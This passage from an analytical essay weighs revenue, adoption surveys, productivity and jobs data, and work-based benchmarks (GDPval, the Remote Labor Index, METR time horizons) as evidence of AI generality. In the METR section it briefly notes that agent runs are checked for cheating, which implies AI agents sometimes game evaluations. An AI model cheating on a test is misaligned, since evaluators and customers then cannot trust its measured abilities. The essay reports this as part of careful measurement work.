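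Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Novelty is a poor explanation for that increase, though it might explain a first purchase. Sales also reflect messy work that is hard to turn into a test, such as updating a company's old software.

Even so, customers mostly pay for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, whether or not the work succeeds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If it reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 to fix a bug, the customer pays $10. If the first attempt fails and the model has to start again, the customer pays $20, so Anthropic's revenue doubles because the model did worse. Suppose the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 then improves until it can fix the same bug with the same number of tokens. At half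 the price per token, the job costs $5, so Anthropic's revenue from it halves even though the technology has improved.

Some customers pay for a model to copy it rather than to use its work. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an immense number of times to train another model on its answers. Such sales suggest that the model is worth copying, but they are little evidence of how many kinds of work it can do.

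A price change can raise or lower revenue without any change in what the AI can do. If a laboratory halves its price and customers triple their usage, revenue rises by 50%. If usage grows by only half, revenue falls by 25%. Investors can also subsidise sales. A laboratory that charges 80 cents for a service that costs a dollar to provide will attract customers who would not pay the full dollar, and all 80 cents count as revenue.

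Competition can move revenue between companies for reasons that have little to do with quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Other customers want cheaper models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one customer who says that some open-source models are just as good "without the price tag". If that customer switched to a free model, AI would do the same work for less revenue.

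Low revenue is therefore also weak evidence against generality, because revenue measures the price of a model's work, which may be far below its value. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, yet those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on its products in the third quarter. If a model did $50 worth of staff work for every dollar spent on it, a company that spent 0.1% of its expenses on the model would get work worth 5% of those expenses.

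### What narrow machine learning earned

Advertising is the clearest example of narrow machine learning that earned enormous sums. When someone opens a web page, a system predicts how likely that person is to click on each available ad. It multiplies each probability by the advertiser's bid to estimate what showing the ad is worth. If one advertiser bids $2 and has a 1% chance of a click, and another bids 60 cents and has a 5% chance, the expected values are 2 cents and 3 cents, so the system shows the second ad. A system that wrongly gave both a 1% chance would show the first and lose a cent on average, and it could repeat that mistake billions of times a day.

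Google and Facebook together earned about $204 billion from advertising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. That is roughly six times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Machine learning doesn't account for all of it, because advertisers were also paying to reach a huge audience, and Google would still have sold advertisements beside its search results with much cruder software. But better predictions, made by systems that couldn't write a letter or plan a journey, raised the value of every page.

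Recommendation systems do a similar job with films, products and videos. In 2015, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix estimated that personalisation and recommendations were saving the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. This is a company's estimate of its own success, but it is useful because they tried to isolate what the software contributed.

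Narrow systems were already earning hundreds of billions of dollars, so another hundred billion would be unsurprising even if no system had become more general. A large revenue total is therefore only weak evidence of greater generality, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Finding out what customers bought is much more useful.

### What customers are buying

The published breakdowns mostly sort revenue by customer or by method of payment. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. A large customer might use Claude for one task or resell it for hundreds, so these figures can't show how varied the work is.

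According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that consumer subscriptions made up only 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026, while consumers accounted for about 40% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's sales might therefore cover a wider range of uses, as one ChatGPT subscriber can ask about homework, recipes and tax on the same day. But a flat monthly fee doesn't show which of those uses made the subscription worth paying for.

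Coding has the best figures of any AI use. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70% of the spending, about $24 billion, in a market that barely existed two years earlier. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with much of the company's growth in early 2026. Anthropic added $3 billion of annualised revenue in January and $11 billion in March. Claude Code also accounted for more than 7% of all changes programmers submitted to GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code.

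Investors seem to expect more than this. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Even the lower figure is about ten times what companies spent on AI coding in 2026. Investors must be counting on a much larger coding market, sales for other kinds of work, or both.

A concentration index can summarise how varied a company's sales are. Economists use the same calculation, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Write each use's share of revenue as a decimal, square it, and add the squares:

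concentration = (share of use 1)² + (share of use 2)² + … + (share of use n)²

Two firms could each have revenue of $10 billion but differ in how varied their business is. If the first gets 80% from coding, 10% from customer service and 10% from legal work, its index, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If the second gets 10% from each of ten uses, its index is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized uses, about 1.5 for the first firm and 10 for the second. If the first firm then doubled its coding sales, its revenue would rise 80% to $18 billion, but its business would become less varied, with an index of about 0.80.

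The result depends heavily on how an analyst defines a use. If the analyst divided the first firm's coding revenue equally among eight categories, such as websites, databases and security repairs, the firm's index would drop from 0.66 to 0.10 even though its sales had not changed. No level of detail is obviously correct. "Coding" is an especially awkward category because a program can do the accounts, run a laboratory instrument or analyse a survey. Counting coding as one use therefore understates the breadth of an agent that can write all of these programs.

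Diverse sales can also come from many narrow products. The second firm might sell one model for ten uses, or ten separate programs, each built for one job. Applying the index to the underlying models as well as to the uses distinguishes these cases.

| Invented firm | Concentration by use | Concentration by model |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, sold mainly for coding | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| One general model, sold equally for ten uses | 0.10 | 1.00 |
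| Ten narrow products with equal sales | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If a real company moved from the first row to the second, its customers would be using one model for a wider range of work. Better selling could explain that as easily as a better model could. To rule out better selling, an analyst would need sales figures for each model, broken down by use, and evidence that customers had tried the older model on the new kinds of work and found it couldn't do them.

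## Adoption, productivity and growth statistics

Revenue figures don't show how many organisations use AI or how much they gain from it. Surveys and usage logs measure adoption, and any large gains should eventually appear in national statistics on output, productivity and jobs. In late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses reported using AI, but its effect on national productivity was still hard to detect.

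### Counting the businesses that use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces changes to the survey's AI question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. By late 2025 about 10% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the broader definition. For example, a bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

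The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the series, puts AI use at 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The share fell to 24.2% in the first round with the new wording and rose to 25.0% in the next, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

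Before that change, the Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition. A warehouse with voice-controlled headsets and a law firm that has Claude draft its contracts would both have counted as users, so the total doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with payment records from Ramp, a company card issuer, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals.

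| Who was counted | What counted as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses with employees (Census Bureau) | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| American, British, German and Australian firms (Yotzov and colleagues) | Active use, as reported by an executive | 69%, published February 2026 |
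| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten, May to June 2026 |
| American individuals (Allen) | Use of generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 |

Much of the difference comes from who is in the sample. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while the Census Bureau gives every business equal weight regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these businesses employed 32% of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but this figure describes Ramp's customers far better than American businesses as a whole. Only about 10% of businesses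 responded to the Census Bureau's detailed survey that winter. If firms that use AI were more likely to respond, the true rate is lower than reported.

A firm also counts as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. Among the firms using AI in that survey, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and 47% for document analysis. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

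### What people ask a general model to do

Usage logs are better evidence of breadth, because they record the many kinds of work people give the same model. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude match a sample of conversations, such as requests to fix a faulty program or plan a lesson, to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The Decoder reports the results for a million conversations from February 2026, in which the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier.

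Coding as a whole made up 35%, more than the top ten tasks combined, because O*NET divides programming into many tasks. As with revenue, the measured concentration depends on how finely an analyst divides coding.

The fall in concentration is poor evidence that Claude became more capable. Programmers were moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which accesses the model through a different channel. Anthropic (2026) also found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. The logs also count each request, such as one for legal advice, regardless of the quality of the response.

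Heavy concentration of use in a few tasks wouldn't prove that a system was narrow, either. Anthropic's 2025 report on the index argues that firms typically adopt an important technology for a few tasks before finding wider uses.

### Effects on output and productivity

The clearest economic effect of AI so far comes from building data centres. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates this effect with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. It compares the economy with and without the spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment that exceeded the 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but, by the paper's estimate, had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

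Imports explain most of the gap. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, which is about 1% of GDP. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, so GDP doesn't change. Furman also simulated the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. In the simulation, the investment and the stock-market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

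These are effects of spending on AI, and the simulation leaves out anything the AI does once it is running. Building a data centre would raise GDP by the same amount even if its chips were only going to be used to choose advertisements, so the result does not measure how general the AI is. Furman also cautions that it comes from only one model.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more relevant measure, since AI that did people's work should raise it. American labour productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, according to Furman's calculations, reported in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point over the whole period. Growth of 2.1% a year compounds to roughly 14% over six and a half years, so AI's share would be about a thirtieth of the total. In November, Furman called the signs of higher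 productivity "debatable and not large".

Others see a larger effect. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marked the start of productivity gains from AI. The blogger aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no gains in the national figures, but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

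The timing of the gains and the industries that produced them count against this reading. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a small set of industries. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that productivity growth slowed in 2026, which weakens the case that AI began to raise productivity in 2025.

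### Effects on jobs

An economy-wide average can hide large effects on a small group, such as people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines this group using payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. Within each age group, it compares occupations such as programming, where AI could do or assist with many tasks, with less exposed occupations. The August 2026 edition uses data through June.

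Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This gap is relative and doesn't mean that 19% of the young workers lost their jobs. For example, if their employment had grown from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations, it would have fallen from 100 to about 89 in the exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily since the first edition in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

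It is hard to be sure that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Mihov argues that some of these companies now use AI as an excuse for redundancies. Comparing young workers with experienced ones in the same occupations helps, since a slump in programming should hurt both groups. But firms in a slump often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people first even without AI.

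Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026 similarly reported no change in employment because of AI, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

These surveys and the payroll study can both be right. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of a firm's staff. A 19% shortfall among them is about 0.4% of the workforce, or four people in a firm of a thousand, which an executive could report as no change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. A fall in jobs for junior programmers and customer-service staff doesn't show whether the AI responsible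 is general or narrow, since one general model or two specialised products could cause it.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more direct way to look for transformative AI in economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines a singularity as a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers and software can replace other inputs. Nordhaus worked out how the economy should change as it approached that point and looked for those changes in American data, mostly from before large language models became widespread.

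The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital such as machines and software. In the standard model:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and workers 60%, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 2, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is multiplied by the square root of 10, and capital's share rises to 68%. If σ is 0.5, the ratio is divided by 10, and capital's share falls to 6%, because machines are so plentiful that another one is worth little without a person to work with it. A singularity driven by accumulating machines requires σ above 1.

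| Quantity | Prediction as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on information goods | Takes a growing share as their prices fall | Not supported |
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Not supported, as growth had slowed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Supported, but the rise was slow |
| Capital relative to output | Rises at an increasing rate | Not supported |
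| Computers and software as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Supported, but the rise was slow |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Not supported |

In the model, wages rise quickly even as capital's share of income grows, because workers get a shrinking share of an economy that is growing explosively. Nordhaus extrapolated the two trends that did fit the predictions and concluded that a singularity was probably a century or more away.

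Some of these indicators have since moved in the predicted direction. Labour's share of income in American business fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, although most of the decline came before generative AI. Furman puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, roughly double its earlier trend, and other private investment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP. Computing's share of the capital stock must therefore be rising faster than before.

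Productivity is the most important test, and the evidence for acceleration there is much weaker. Furman's preferred forecast is that annual growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. Nordhaus's mechanism relies on computing becoming cheaper, but Carollo and colleagues found that memory chip prices had risen. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, so the cost of a given AI task is probably still falling.

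Passing Nordhaus's tests wouldn't show whether AI is general. He was testing how well machines replace labour across the economy, and many narrow machines could do that together. Factory robots that only weld cars, for example, also raise capital's share of income if they replace enough welders.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Weak productivity figures could mean that AI isn't very capable, or that organisations are slow to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour the second explanation. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects more than its capabilities will.

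Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as one example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new medicines, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster.

When factory owners first adopted electric motors, they used them to replace a central steam engine and left the rest of the factory unchanged, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In Anthropic's interviews, too, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

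*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the AI company worked six times as many hours as employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

Critics of this position say such delays occur because current AI still needs people to work with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a "drop-in remote worker" would be easier to adopt than today's chatbots, because a company could give it a job as it would a new employee. The economic effect might then arrive suddenly. New companies staffed mainly by AI could also compete with firms that failed to reorganise.

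The strength of this reply depends on how much of a job AI can do. If AI does 80% of a job a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole job gets only about 4.8 times faster. If AI can also do the remaining 20% that fast, the whole job gets a hundred times faster. A seemingly modest increase in the share of tasks AI can do could therefore remove most of the delay.

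Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models jobs as bundles of tasks. Its outcomes for 2030 range from business as usual to growth faster than any in economic history, depending on how capable AI is and how extensively firms use it.

Kapoor and colleagues argue convincingly that even AI that could substitute for every office worker would still have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and court dates. Their argument is weaker if they infer from the slow adoption of current AI that firms would also be slow to adopt a much more complete substitute, since firms haven't yet had one to adopt.

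### The productivity J-curve

Organisational change can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this as a J-curve in 2021, and the New York Fed (2026) has applied it to AI. For example, a firm with 100 employees might make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI, and the other ninety make 93 units. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statisticians don't count it as output, so measured productivity falls by 7%. The next year all 100 employees work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 24%, which overstates the improvement because some of the work behind it was done the year before.

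Furman told 冯 that companies are at different points on this curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now. Most haven't yet used it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have found ways to make large gains.

The J-curve is weak as an explanation because it fits almost any result, since weak growth can count as the dip and strong growth as the recovery. It can be tested only if someone specifies how long the dip should last. Brynjolfsson's claim that the recovery had begun by early 2026 is useful partly because later data can contradict it.

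### The same statistics from narrow and general systems

High adoption doesn't require general AI. Nearly every business filters its email for spam, often with machine learning. If businesses read the Census Bureau's question strictly and counted these filters as AI, reported adoption would be close to 100% even if none of them used chatbots.

Weak growth doesn't rule out general AI, either. A rough estimate of AI's effect on national productivity is:

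productivity gain ≈ share of workers at firms that use AI × share of their time spent on affected tasks × time saved on those tasks

Suppose firms with a third of all workers use a hundred specialised programs, which affect 4% of their employees' working time and save 30% of that 4%. The productivity gain is 0.33 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.4%. Now suppose the same firms have one general model that could help with half of all their work, but managers have so far approved it for only 4%. The gain is again about 0.4%. Adoption and productivity gains are the same in both economies, although the second has far more room to grow.

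A moderate acceleration would be ambiguous too, because narrow tools can also produce one. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, to about 3% a year, as firms installed ordinary computers and software and learned to use them. Growth of 10% a year across many unrelated industries would be much stronger evidence of general AI, because no collection of narrow tools has produced it in an advanced economy. But if organisations take years to adopt new technology, general AI could exist long before the growth appears.

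## Tests built from paid work and task length

Adoption and productivity figures depend on both what AI can do and how quickly organisations adopt it. Researchers can avoid this by giving AI systems real work and comparing the results with a professional's. In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The AGI Society includes it in a list of proposed tests for general intelligence.

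OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and testing for this would require much the same method. Evaluators would sample occupations, collect real assignments from people who do those jobs, and have both an AI and a human expert complete them. Other experts would compare the results without knowing which came from the AI. The evaluators would then weight each kind of work by its economic value, with "most" meaning more than half of the total value.

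### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's version of this test. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the highest-earning occupations in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. People in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, software developers and registered nurses, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

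Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

The first published results cover 220 of the tasks. Graders from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took them more than an hour. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

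Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of the seven models. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. Readers therefore couldn't check the claim against the benchmark closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

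The percentages are also easy to misread because they count ties in the model's favour. Suppose a model's work is better than the expert's in 25% of comparisons, equal in 25% and worse in 50%. Its score of 50% could be mistaken for parity, even though the expert wins twice as often. A claim that AI outperforms people requires the model to win more comparisons than it loses.

Even a perfect score on GDPval would leave most of the economy untested. Its 44 occupations account for under a third of the more than $10 trillion that American employees earn each year, and it includes only the parts of those jobs that produce a digital file. The test could include a nurse's report on a patient, but not the care the nurse gave.

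### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are pieces of a job, but Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from whole freelance projects. They hired freelancers through Upwork, a website where businesses commission remote work, and bought samples of jobs the freelancers had already completed. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large projects raised the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

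Each AI agent received the client's brief and the files needed for the job. Three evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects for which a majority said yes.

The best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each automated five and GPT-5 four, so the ranking depended on one or two projects. Manus's six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. These agents date from 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

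Many of the failures were basic. About 36% of the submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or empty files. One agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders did, probably because so much of the work was obviously unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

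### Why the two tests disagree

The kind of work is a better explanation for the gap between the two tests than the choice of models, since both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GDPval leans towards documents, presentations and spreadsheets, which suit language models. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately looked beyond software, research and writing, and many of their projects required an agent to inspect a moving image or a three-dimensional object and correct its own mistakes.

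An agent's score also depends on the size of the assignment. Suppose an agent does each step of a project acceptably 70% of the time, and a client will accept the project only if every step is right. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it will complete 0.7^10, or about 3%, of ten-step projects, while an evaluator who graded the steps separately would report 70%. Real errors are not independent, and good agents correct some of them, but the calculation shows how a system that looks nearly competent on individual tasks can fail almost every project.

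An AI with a low success rate on whole projects can still have economic value. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model first and does the work alone if the result is unsatisfactory. With a seven-hour task, an hour for checking and a success rate of 47.6%, the expert would spend an average of 1 + (0.524 × 7) = 4.7 hours, saving about a third of the time. With a 2.5% success rate, the expert would spend an average of 7.8 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model.

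Both tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The person who set the task has already worked out what needs doing and gathered the files. GDPval's tasks don't involve talking to coworkers or using private company software, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with a client or a team. It also excludes work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

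But these tests are much better evidence of generality than revenue is, because one model has to attempt every occupation. Mazeika and colleagues observe that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having learned the specific test projects, would probably have many of the general skills it needed for new jobs too.

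The condition about learning the test projects is important. OpenAI has published the 220 GDPval tasks, while Mazeika and colleagues keep all but ten of their projects private. A laboratory can also raise its scores without copying the questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "targeted training for professional environments". Such training may help customers, but the higher scores it produces are weak evidence of greater generality.

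### Newer tests of computer work

OpenAI reported results on several newer tests instead of a GDPval score. It classifies Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 as tests of computer use and AutomationBench as a test of professional work. OSWorld 2.0 succeeds a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs, such as a spreadsheet or a web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol, shown in the table, is OpenAI's previous leading model.

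| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |

Astra led on all three, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 ranged from 2.4 to 14.5 percentage points. The AutomationBench result alone would suggest that professional ability had more than doubled between two OpenAI models, while Agents' Last Exam shows a modest improvement. Neither result is wrong, because each test's average depends on which kinds of work its designers included.

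The OSWorld score includes partial credit, so it can be higher than the percentage of tasks that Astra finished. If every task had four stages and a model always completed three, it would score 75% without finishing any task. OpenAI also used a subset of tasks that need no internet connection, and reported each model's best score at any level of effort. Astra was faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

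### How METR measures task length

The evaluation organisation METR introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system has an even chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI runs for two hours.

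METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable measurements and uses an expert's estimate.

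Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which the agent cheated. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^β)

H is the 50% horizon, because a task of length H gives a success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the H and β that best fit the results and can then calculate the horizon for any other success rate.

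When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

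If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on those that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many very short tasks and a few faulty ones would heavily affect the result. Employers often need that level of reliability, so a 50% horizon can sound far more useful than it is.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore explains only part of how hard it is for AI.

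### The latest horizons

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that includes much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

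METR's headline figures give the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so a working week presumably means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. If Astra's curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. This is a calculation, not a METR measurement, though METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates.

The longest horizons are the least certain. In METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those (METR, 2026). If a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, where the fitted curve is largely guesswork. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update has more long tasks, but most of their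 human times are again estimates.

Small choices in the analysis now affect the results more. METR (2026) found a mistake in how it had handled regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

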